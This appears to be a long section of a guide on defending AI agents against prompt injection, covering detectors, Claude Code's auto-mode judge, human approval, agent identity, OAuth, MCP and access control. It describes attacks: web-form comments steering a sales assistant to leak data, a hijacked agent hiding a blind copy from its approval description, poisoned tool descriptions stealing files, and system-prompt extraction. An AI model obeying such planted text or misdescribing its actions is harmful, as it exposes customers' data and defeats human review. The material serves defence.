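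Cloud platforms sell hosted filters, such as Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Google's Model Armor. Wizwand's *Inference Latency on Multi-turn Adversarial Defense Latency Benchmark (inference)* lists their delays as 77 and 81 milliseconds. These figures are rough at best, because the same list gives Meta's Prompt Guard 2 a delay of 4 milliseconds, far below what Meta measured.

There is even less evidence on how much the hosted filters detect. Liu left them out because they are closed. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that their own company's product beat the cloud providers' guardrails. However, they tested jailbreaks that a user spreads over several messages, which are very different from a comment in a web form. Dana's company would have to test such a service on its own leads.

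### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company grows and its agents read 100,000 documents a day, of which 10 are hostile. It buys a detector that catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless documents. No detector in Liu's table did that well on all three benchmarks. On an average day, the detector flags 9.5 of the 10 hostile documents and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

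The detector is as accurate as before, but hostile documents are so rare that false alarms on harmless ones far outnumber them. A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would need almost 34 hours to review one day's alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research concluding that this imbalance makes a very low false-alarm rate a primary requirement for any detector in real use.

The table shows what a lower rate would achieve if detection stayed at 95%.

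| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% |

To get fewer false alarms, the company has to raise the threshold, but then more attacks score below it and detection falls below 95%. How far to raise it depends on what the software does with a flagged lead. If it discards every flagged lead, the company loses 1,000 potential customers a day at the 1% setting, so it needs a very high threshold. If the software only adds a warning for the model, a false alarm does little harm and the threshold can be low.

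A low false-alarm rate is also hard to prove. When a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless documents, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that a rate is below 0.01% therefore takes around 30,000 harmless documents. Few published tests are that large, but a company could run the detector on its own archive of old leads.

A classifier's accuracy also depends on the kind of document. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) of Ivo AI, a contract review company, tested 11 classifiers on legal contracts, which are full of sentences that tell someone what they must do. One classifier flagged 92% of the 683 clean contracts in their own collection, while others flagged almost none but also missed the planted instructions. Horizon-Labs, which hardly ever raised a false alarm on tool outputs, flagged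 15% of the clean contracts. Long contracts are more prone to false alarms because the software splits them into segments and flags the whole contract if it flags any segment.

Heimann and colleagues had more success with two language models in sequence. The cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 screened every contract, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed only the ones Haiku had flagged. Together they caught 90% of the planted instructions with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus on every contract. But by the 3/*n* rule, zero false alarms out of 683 is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.4%, or around 440 false alarms a day at the imaginary company.

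### A second model that judges actions

Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design in Claude Code, its programming agent, but applies it to tool calls. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the system, which replaces most requests for the user's approval. One check scans tool results and adds a warning if they seem to contain an injection. A second model decides whether the user authorised a risky action before it runs.

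This second model, the judge, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of tools or the agent's own explanations, so planted text can't reach it directly and a hijacked agent can't justify its actions to it. In Dana's example, the judge would see her request for a summary and a proposed email to an unknown address, which plainly don't match. But if Dana says "reply to the third lead", the judge can't tell whether the address in the tool call came from that lead.

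The judge first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reviews the action with longer reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

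BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a less favourable result from a test of 128 DevOps scenarios. The tasks were routine, such as cleaning up branches or restarting services, and the testers varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The system missed 81% of the risky actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the judge, because Claude Code lets some actions, such as editing files within a project, bypass it.

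Anthropic has since strengthened the system, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge's miss rate on synthetic attacks built by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 indirect injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The guardrail accounts for little of that result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without it. A guardrail made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was more vulnerable without one. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

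### The output filter that never leaked

The strongest claim for any guardrail comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026). Deep, Emmons and colleagues hid an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code in a system prompt. An attacking agent then tried to extract these secrets by chatting with the model. It sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and built on whatever had worked.

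The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. One configuration had no defence, and six had a single defence each. Four of those six relied on wording in the prompt, one screened the user's messages, and one used an output filter, ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Of the last two configurations, one combined all six defences and the other combined all but the output filter.

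Each single defence except the output filter eventually leaked all or nearly all it was meant to protect. Screening the user's messages failed first, in round 39, although it used both text patterns and a second language model. Repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt held out longest, until round 277. Neither configuration with the output filter leaked anything in what Deep and colleagues count as 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which makes 30,000, so the smaller figure may be the total for each configuration.)

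But the filter had an easy task. The secrets were three fixed strings that never belonged in a reply, so the code could search for them. The researchers also measured leaks by searching for the exact text of the secrets, the bot's name, or seven consecutive words of the system prompt. The filter therefore blocked almost exactly what the score counted. If the model had spelled a secret backwards or encoded it, the reply would have passed the filter and not counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they didn't test indirect injection or conversations that build up over several messages. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends its tools.

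The result does apply to passwords and access keys. A company should search for them in every outgoing text and, as Deep and colleagues advise, avoid putting them in the prompt at all. The result doesn't apply to the customer data in Dana's database, because Dana is supposed to see deal sizes and email addresses, so a filter can't block them everywhere. A search for the exact value of a customer's contract also misses a paraphrase such as "a little over two million".

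A filter that searches for secrets misses harmful actions that contain none, such as a tool call that replaces a customer's contact address because of an injected instruction. Writing the filter in ordinary code does not guarantee protection either. Salesforce's Trusted URLs, which failed in SalesBleed, was also a fixed rule applied to output.

In the same study, combining the weaker defences was still worthwhile. Without the output filter, the combination allowed 23 small leaks in 5,000 attacks, none of which contained a secret.

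### What a person has to see before approving

Human approval is also a guardrail, in which a person reviews a proposed tool call before it runs. It makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo or that affect people outside the company. In Claude Code, Anthropic's default rules stop the agent from destroying data or sending it out, weakening security settings, using credentials it finds, or changing shared systems without review. Similarly, Dana's assistant would need her approval to email an address that isn't in the customer's record, write to many people at once, or change a contact address. It can read leads and add a note to a record without her approval.

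Approval offers little protection if the reviewer doesn't know what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, an approval prompt showed the command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run.

An approval step can be weaker if the agent writes the description that the reviewer sees. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to email a report to her boss. The agent has been hijacked, so it adds a blind copy to the attacker and describes everything except that copy. Fifteen current language models, acting as reviewers, all approved the email based on the agent's description. They all refused when they were shown a card that separate software had generated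 from the actual tool call, with both recipients in the title.

Across all 23 attacks, the card raised the share that the models refused from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text that looked suspicious. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test people, so the experiment shows that the agent's description left out the necessary information, but not how carefully Dana would read a better one. In simulations where the reviewer simply believed the agent's explanation, the card didn't help until the researchers removed the explanation.

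The approval must also apply to one exact operation. If Dana approves "send email" in general, or approves the current session, a hijacked assistant can get her consent for a harmless message and then send a different one. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, this kind of substitution worked every time when the approval was not tied to the operation's details. European payment rules address the same problem by linking each authorisation code to an amount and a payee.

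A sound procedure for `send_email` would go like this:

1. The assistant proposes the call, and software outside its control stores it with every argument, including all recipients and the full text.
2. That software computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the call changes.
3. It generates the card from the stored call and shows it to Dana.
4. Dana's approval covers that digest only, works once and soon expires.
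5. The software sends the stored email. It doesn't ask the assistant to submit the call again.

In the reference design, the user also approved on a phone. This made no measurable difference in the experiments because none of the simulated attackers had taken over the screen that displayed the card. A phone would help if the attacker controlled Dana's computer, or if the company later had to prove that she had agreed.

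### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment that Anthropic described in August, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

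Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. The gap is still too wide for that alone to explain, and a company that has Dana approve dozens of actions a day shouldn't rely on her to catch the bad one.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 file-damage reports, the user had arranged for the agent's actions to go ahead automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadline pressure rather than trust. If an agent widened its own permissions based on Dana's past approvals, it could be relying on approvals she gave because she was tired. But usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the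 agent more often, even though they also turn on automatic approval more often, so experience doesn't simply make people careless.

Defenders of human approval reply that the problem is the number and quality of the requests. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual actions. Some of them surely just want a different plan, but they are evidently reading the one they are shown. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic also cut the number of requests by 84% by letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little harm.

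Each of these methods has weaknesses. A sandbox protects only if someone has configured it correctly, and a standing permission for a type of action allows harmful cases as well as ordinary ones. Dana would approve a plan before the assistant reads the leads, so an injected instruction could still change how the assistant carries it out. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the only alternative commercial agents offer to constant prompts is often a language model that reviews actions, and that users may have little control over it.

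Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off with reviewers who grew less careful after every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions if the system never asked, 35% if it asked about everything, and 31% if it asked only about amounts and new payees. In the last case, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions the system had allowed without asking. The rate at which reviewers tired was an assumption, and changing it changed which policy came out best.

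Asking less often therefore helps only if the company chooses the right actions to ask about. It could reasonably let Dana's assistant email known customers without asking her, and require her approval for each new address. She would probably read the few requests that appeared, but she would get none if the assistant sent one customer's deal details to another known customer.

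## Whose identity and authority does an agent act with?

An injected instruction that gets past the guardrails still has to pass the database's permission check. The database checks the credential sent with the tool call, so how much the check protects depends largely on whose credential the software attaches.

Suppose that Omar, a sales administrator who can read and change records in every region, built Dana's assistant. He could have connected it to the database in four ways:

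| The assistant uses | Whose permissions the database checks | What an injected instruction could reach | Who appears in the database log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's login | Dana's | Everything Dana can reach, needed for the task or not | Dana |
| Omar's login | Omar's, whoever is asking | Every region, with Omar's right to change records | Omar |
| A shared service account | The account's | Everything that any of its users needs | The account, but no user |
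| Its own identity, on behalf of Dana | Dana's and the assistant's | Only what both may reach | The assistant and Dana |

### Borrowed and shared logins

People already often let agents log in as them, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the American standards institute. When the assistant uses Dana's login, the database applies her permissions correctly and refuses to return records for South. But the same login may open her mailbox and the expenses system, which the assistant doesn't need. And if the assistant emails a customer list to a stranger, Dana can't prove that she didn't do it herself. NIST sees the same problem in agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account.

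A less obvious problem with Omar's login is that everyone who can chat with the assistant, including interns, has his permissions, within the limits of its three tools. Within those limits, they also get any access he gains later. If Dana asks for the largest deals in South, which she isn't allowed to see, the software attaches Omar's credential to the query, so the database returns the rows, and the assistant, again a confused deputy, shows them to her.

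Omar could add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to show each user only her own region's data, but models follow such rules unreliably. The risk from outsiders also grows, because someone who plants a lead through the web form can reach every region's data even if the most junior employee opens the lead. Some agent platforms still let builders set an agent to run with their own credentials.

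A service account belongs to software instead of a person. It keeps working when Omar leaves, and the company can remove rights that only Omar needed. But if sales staff in both regions use the assistant, the account must be able to read both regions' data, so Dana can again ask for South's. Reports on SalesBleed differ on whether the agent used the employee's permissions or its own.

NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. The database can then check and record both the agent and its operator. This works less well for an agent that sorts leads at night, when no user's permissions can limit it. Such an agent needs narrow permissions of its own and an employee who answers for it. The identity vendor SailPoint also promotes assigning a human owner to every agent, according to SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front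 line of enterprise security* (2026).

### The intersection rule

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define a task grant as part of the user's authority, which an agent receives under stated conditions and within the limits of company policy. Most agents also have a ceiling, the most they may ever do for anyone. Together these give a simple rule:

*effective authority = user's permissions ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task's grant ∩ organisational policy*

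The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, so the assistant may do something only if all four allow it. For example, Dana asks the assistant to summarise this week's leads and suggest whom to call first. Omar has set the assistant's ceiling to let it read records in every region but never delete any. The company also bars all agents from accounts involved in a merger.

| Action | Dana | Ceiling | Grant | Policy | Result |
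|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this week's leads in North | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Check whether a lead is already a customer in North | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Make the same check on an account involved in a merger | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Read a North customer's deal size | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Delete a lead in North | Yes | No | No | Yes | Blocked |
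| Read leads in South | No | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |

Dana could look up the deal size herself, but the assistant can't during this task because summarizing leads doesn't require it. An instruction to look up deal sizes, planted in a comment, would therefore fail even if the model followed it.

The grant is the hardest of the four to write because Dana states a goal, not a list of permissions. A company can prepare a fixed grant for each common task. Researchers have also built systems in which a model picks the permissions that best match the request, but it can pick wrongly. The model should at least choose before it reads any text from outsiders.

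An agent may also find during a task that it needs more access. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising some limited exploration first and treating any expansion as a separate request. They distinguish information that settles a choice within the access already granted from text that would widen that access. If a user lets an agent send a report to a partner's contact, the agent may use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob doesn't authorise the agent to do so, however relevant the document looks.

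Different ways of doing a task also need different permissions. The assistant could rank the leads from their comments alone, or download every account in North and compare them. Each permission in the second plan might be necessary for that plan but not for the task. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent look for a plan that fits its existing permissions before asking for more.

The formula leaves out the permissions of whoever wrote the text that the model is processing, such as the stranger who filled in the web form. David C's preferred rule would in effect add these as a fifth set, which is nearly empty for a web form. Without it, an attacker can still plant a comment that leads the agent to misuse anything inside the grant.

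### Passing on authority with OAuth

OAuth is the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may access your calendar. The app gets an access token, a string that a service accepts as proof of permission, and never learns the user's password. These tokens are unrelated to the tokens a language model processes. Labels called scopes, such as `leads.read`, specify what an access token allows.

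RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, describes token exchange, in which software trades one token for another that suits the next step. For Dana's request, the exchange could go like this:

1. Dana signs in with the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens.
2. Before the assistant's first query, the surrounding software sends this server one token that identifies Dana and another that identifies the assistant. It asks for access to the records database with the scope `leads.read`.
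3. The server checks both tokens and the company's rules. It then issues a new token with Dana as the subject and the assistant as the actor, which works only at the records database and expires after five minutes.
4. The software attaches the new token to the query. The database checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this database, and applies Dana's permissions.
5. The database returns the leads for North and logs both names.

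RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Dana. The query still works, but the log doesn't show that the assistant was involved. The standard leaves the choice of which tokens to issue to the server's policy, so the company has to add the intersection rule to that policy.

Scopes can be too coarse to express that rule. Suppose Dana approves one email, with a particular text, to the third lead. If the software turns her approval into a token with the scope `mail.send`, the mail service will accept that token for an email to anyone. Zhou and Zhang use a similar case to show that the user's limits can be lost as a request passes between components, even when every component follows its own rules.

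Newer standards are designed to preserve more detail about what was authorised. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, which replace a coarse label with a more exact description of the permission. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, which carry the context of the original request from one service to the next so that authority can be narrowed along the way. CAPMAS, a research system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, uses tokens called macaroons. An agent can add a restriction such as "North only" before passing a macaroon to a sub-agent, and cryptography prevents the sub-agent from removing it.

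Short lifetimes limit the harm from a stolen token. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so a thief needs the key as well. But an attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't have to steal anything, because the assistant makes the request with its own token. Only limiting what that token allows the assistant to do helps against this kind of attack.

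### The rules for MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. If the company puts `query_records` on an MCP server, any agent that supports the standard can use it. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an agent's software to name the server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for others. A server also can't forward the token it received to another system, such as the CRM, but needs a separate token from that system's authorization server. Without these rules, a malicious calendar server could take the token Dana's assistant sent it and present it to the customer database.

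The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Under its *Key Changes* (2026), software must not reuse one authorization server's credentials at another, and must check the issuer when a server's response names one. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of this is new to OAuth, but that mix-ups matter more because agents connect to many more servers across company boundaries.

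Two of the clarifications Tabata describes help with long tasks but make least privilege harder to maintain. When an agent needs extra permissions midway, its software should keep the scopes it had already requested, so its access tends to grow during the task. Software can also request refresh tokens, which let it get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. A five-minute limit on access tokens provides much less protection if an attacker steals the refresh token.

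MCP's security rules also use the term "confused deputy", but for a server that relays requests and lets an attacker obtain a token without the user's consent. The rules don't stop an agent with a valid token from following planted instructions.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page makes authorization optional, so companies can skip it. The page also advises against using its scheme for tool servers that exchange messages with the agent directly on the user's computer. These servers usually take their credentials from the local environment, often from a configuration file, and NIST lists configuration files among the places where people leave keys unprotected.

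### Keeping secrets away from the agent

The model never needs to see an access token, because the software around it attaches the credentials. Some designs go further and give the credentials to a separate intermediary. In MiniScope, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, the intermediary makes requests for the agent during a session without giving it anything it could reuse. In SUDP, another system in the survey, the intermediary also checks that the user approved the exact operation and then carries it out itself.

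A planted comment can't make the assistant reveal a key it doesn't have, but it can still get the assistant to ask the intermediary for customer records. SUDP's check on each operation therefore matters as much as keeping the key from the assistant.

Users can undo this separation by typing secrets into the chat. MCP's elicitation feature lets a tool server request more information from the user, and NIST warns that agents could use it to obtain passwords. MCP's documentation advises against using the feature for sensitive information. Dana's company should tell its staff that the assistant will never need their passwords.

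### Where the standards and products stand

NIST has no finished standard for agent identity. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the blog post *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

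The project is still at an early stage, and NCCoE is asking for comments on its scope and on whether to build a demonstration at all (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page that uses "SI" for "super intelligence"). On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. These are more immediately useful, though they cover tokens in general.

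Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises submissions from Okta, Cloudflare, Twilio and others. The software companies broadly agree that agents should have verifiable identities with narrow permissions that a company can revoke at machine speed. They regard NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as the right foundation, but incomplete for agents.

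Vendors are introducing their own controls without waiting for NIST. In 2025 Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which lists agents in the same directory as a company's staff. Okta announced Cross App Access the same year, which lets a company's central login service, rather than each employee, decide which applications an agent may connect to. SailPoint promotes just-in-time access, in which an agent holds a permission only while it needs it, and has a partnership with Amazon involving AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, reports that Nvidia joined them in September 2026 with its Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software controls on running agents with optional monitoring in hardware.

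These products mostly help a company register its agents and manage their credentials. Registering an agent doesn't determine what access it needs to "summarise this week's leads", so a company can buy one of these products and still give the assistant far too much access.

### Who wrote the tool?

Tools have identities too. The model chooses and uses tools based on text descriptions, and in MCP each server supplies the descriptions of its own tools. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated what it called tool poisoning with a tool that appeared to add two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents along in an extra argument. The interface didn't display the full description, so the user saw a simple calculator and approved it.

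In another demonstration, the company's researchers changed a tool's description after the user had approved the tool. Their server first offered a harmless fact of the day, then supplied a new description that made the agent send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker through a separate, genuine WhatsApp server. The WhatsApp server's permission checks did not prevent this because the agent was allowed to send messages.

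Dana's company faces the same risk if someone adds a third-party calendar tool to the assistant. A sentence in that tool's description could change how the assistant uses `send_email`, even though nobody has edited `send_email` itself.

ETDI, a 2025 research proposal, has providers sign each tool's definition, which includes its description, version number and required permissions. The agent's software checks the signature and compares the definition with the one the company approved. If the provider changes even one sentence, someone has to approve the definition again.

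That would have caught the switched description in the WhatsApp demonstration. It wouldn't necessarily have caught the calculator's description, which was malicious from the start, because a signature proves who wrote a description but doesn't show whether it is malicious. Somebody at the company has to read the full description before approving it.

A tool's behaviour may also change while its signed definition stays the same. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that keeps its name and arguments but begins forwarding data to an outside service. They propose "effect contracts" that list what a tool may read, what it may change, and what it may send to whom. Software could compare the contract with the user's grant before each call. Keeping such contracts accurate is an open problem, especially for outside services whose code the company can't inspect.

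### When authority changes during the task

An action may no longer be authorised when it happens, even if the agent's permissions are narrow and the tool is trustworthy. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent with permission to buy one item. It delegates to two sub-agents and allows each one purchase. Each sub-agent has a valid credential and stays within its limit, but together they buy two items.

To prevent this, the sub-agents have to share a record of the remaining allowance. A sub-agent reserves an item before buying it, and the software must check the remaining quantity and make the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise two sub-agents could both see one item left and both take it.

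Retries cause the same problem even with only one agent. If the shop doesn't reply in time, the purchase may still have gone through, and a second attempt could buy a second item. Programmers usually solve this by giving both attempts the same identifier, so the shop can recognise the repeat. But after a timeout an agent may change its plan, split the order or go to another shop, and then the identifiers no longer match. Until someone finds out what happened to the first order, the software has to count that item as possibly bought, which may hold up legitimate work.

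Revoking a permission has similar limits. If the company revokes the assistant's access to customer accounts, the assistant can't read any more of them, but the accounts it has already read remain in its context, and it can still use them in an email. Revocation can also take a few minutes to work, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked.

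Revoking a token also doesn't cancel a request the assistant has already sent or recall a message that has been delivered. If Dana notices a wrong address while the message is waiting in the mail service's queue, she needs that service to cancel it.

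## How do role-based and attribute-based access control limit an agent?

Once the database has identified a request as coming from the assistant on Dana's behalf, it still needs a policy to decide whether to allow it. Most policies follow one of two models, both older than AI agents. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to job roles, while attribute-based access control (ABAC) applies rules to facts about the requester, the data and the circumstances. In both, ordinary software makes the decision, so an attacker can't change it by wording a request more persuasively. But the attacker can still get the agent to do anything the policy allows.

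### Roles

David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of NIST set out RBAC in 1992, and it became an American national standard in 2004. The model has users, roles and permissions. A permission is an operation on an object, such as reading the accounts table. Two relations connect them:

- The user assignment, *UA* ⊆ *Users* × *Roles*, lists who holds which role.
- The permission assignment, *PA* ⊆ *Permissions* × *Roles*, lists what each role may do.

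Nobody holds a permission directly. A user opens a session and activates some of their roles in it. The session *s* may use a permission *p* only if one of its active roles carries that permission:

*s may use p ⇔ (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s*

Sessions are useful for agents because a session can activate only some of a user's roles. Omar, who administers records in every region, may also hold the ordinary sales role. When he asks the assistant to summarise leads, the software can open a session with only the sales role, so an instruction planted in a lead can't make the assistant use his administrator rights. NIST's 2001 proposal for the standard noted that a user could be an autonomous agent, but limited the term to human beings for simplicity.

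### Attributes

In ABAC, the decision is a function of four inputs:

*decision(subject, resource, action, environment) ∈ {permit, deny}*

*Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) summarises NIST's guide to attribute-based access control (ABAC), Special Publication 800-162. Each rule names the operations it covers and sets conditions on attributes of the subject making the request (such as role and department), the resource (such as type and sensitivity) and the environment (such as time and network). The system permits a request that satisfies at least one rule and denies all others. In the paper's example of a university library, one rule lets science faculty borrow journals during opening hours.

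In attribute-based access control, a role can be one of the attributes, so a company can keep its roles and add conditions to them. For an agent, useful attributes also include the arguments of the tool call and what it did earlier in the session.

### Three requests to the sales assistant

Suppose Dana's company starts with RBAC. It creates one role, sales representative, which may read leads and accounts, add notes to records and send email. It then tries ABAC, with three rules:

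1. The assistant may read leads and accounts in the user's own region.
2. It may add notes to those records, but it may not change any other field.
3. It may send email to the contacts listed on accounts in the user's region.

The table shows how each policy treats three requests that the assistant makes for Dana. It includes a version of RBAC with a separate role for each region.

| Request | RBAC, one sales role | RBAC, a role per region | ABAC |
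|---|---|---|---|
| Read an account in North | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the accounts of every region | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email North's deal sizes to an outside address | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

With a single sales role, Dana can read every region's accounts because the permission covers the whole table. The company can prevent this by dividing the accounts by region and creating a role for each. Regional roles can't block the email, because a role either allows sending email or doesn't. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) blocks it by checking the recipient against the customer records.

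If the email rule accepted any address in the company's records, attackers could qualify by typing their own address into the web form. Without the ban on changing other fields, the assistant could add an attacker's address to an account's contact details and then write to it. The email rule also prevents the assistant from answering a new lead on its own, so Dana has to approve that email or send it herself.

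An injected instruction can still do harm without violating either policy. Suppose the attacker works for one of Dana's smaller customers and uses the comment in the web form to ask the assistant to mention a competitor's deal size in its next email to the attacker's company. Both accounts are in North and the recipient is a genuine contact, so every check passes. To catch this, software would have to track data after the agent has read it and detect that part of the email came from another customer's record.

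### Too many roles, or too many attributes

A company with 8 regions, 5 job types and 3 levels of confidentiality could need 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 roles, and each new region would add 15 more. Administrators call this role explosion. In ABAC, a single condition requiring the account's region to match the user's covers all current and future regions.

The work then shifts to keeping the attributes correct. When Dana transfers to South, someone has to change her region in the staff directory, or she and her assistant can still read North's accounts. Every account needs a correct region too. More and Sural describe writing and maintaining ABAC rules as complex, costly and error-prone, and as a main obstacle to wider use, but they give no figure for the cost.

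Attackers may also try to get around a rule by changing the attributes it relies on. If a rule loosened restrictions for leads marked "existing customer", and the web form had a box for that, strangers could tick it. A company should base permissions only on fields that neither outsiders nor the agent can change.

### Deciding and enforcing

NIST's guide separates the component that makes a decision from the one that carries it out. The policy decision point applies the rules. The policy enforcement point sits where the request has to pass, and lets it through or stops it. When the assistant proposes an email for Dana, they work together like this:

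1. The enforcement point, in the software around the model, holds the `send_email` call before it runs.
2. It sends the decision point the tool's name, its arguments, and the identities of Dana and the assistant.
3. The decision point looks up what is missing, here whether the recipient is a contact on an account in North, and applies the rules.
4. The enforcement point runs the call or returns an error, and the model can then try something else.

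This split lets a company keep one set of rules for all its agents and change those rules without editing any agent's code. The company also has to choose what happens when the decision point doesn't respond. The safe choice is to block the call, although an outage will then stop the agents from working.

The company needs an enforcement point at the tool call and another at the database, because different information is available at each. A check at the tool call can take into account that Dana asked for a summary and that the assistant has just read text from a stranger. The database usually receives only a query and a credential, but it controls which rows are returned. If a bug in `query_records` turns a request for North into a request for every region, the check at the tool call still allows it because the argument is "North". A database rule still withholds the other regions' rows.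 That rule also covers scripts and forgotten tools that reach the data by another route.

Some systems add a check before the model chooses a tool. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a proxy for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools. The proxy uses attributes to hide tools the agent isn't allowed to use. It also checks each call, and in the experiments it stopped every unauthorised one. That result assumes that nobody has planted malicious tool descriptions and that the agent can't pass its task to another agent with broader permissions.

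### Progent: a policy for each task

A fixed policy for the sales assistant has to allow everything the assistant might need on any day. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) narrows these permissions by giving the agent a separate policy for each request. Each rule allows or forbids a tool call depending on the call's arguments. Forbidding rules take priority, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. For Dana's summary, the policy might allow `query_records` only for leads in North and leave out `send_email`.

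A language model writes this policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. But agents often discover what access they need during a task, so the model can also propose changes after a tool returns a result, when an injected instruction could influence it. Progent therefore compares each proposal with the current policy using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied. If the proposal allows nothing that the current policy blocks, Progent applies it automatically. Any expansion needs approval, either from a person or under a rule set beforehand, so an attacker who fools the model into proposing a wider policy still can't put it into force without that approval.

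Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The share of attack scenarios that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. To imitate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every policy expansion. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so Dana would get few requests.

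They also tried three adaptive attacks, including injected text that asked the model to permit more tools and an automated search for better attack texts. Attack success rose only slightly. But they left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, equally legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions for the task. The email that reveals a competitor's deal size could get through for the same reason if Dana had asked the assistant to write to that customer.

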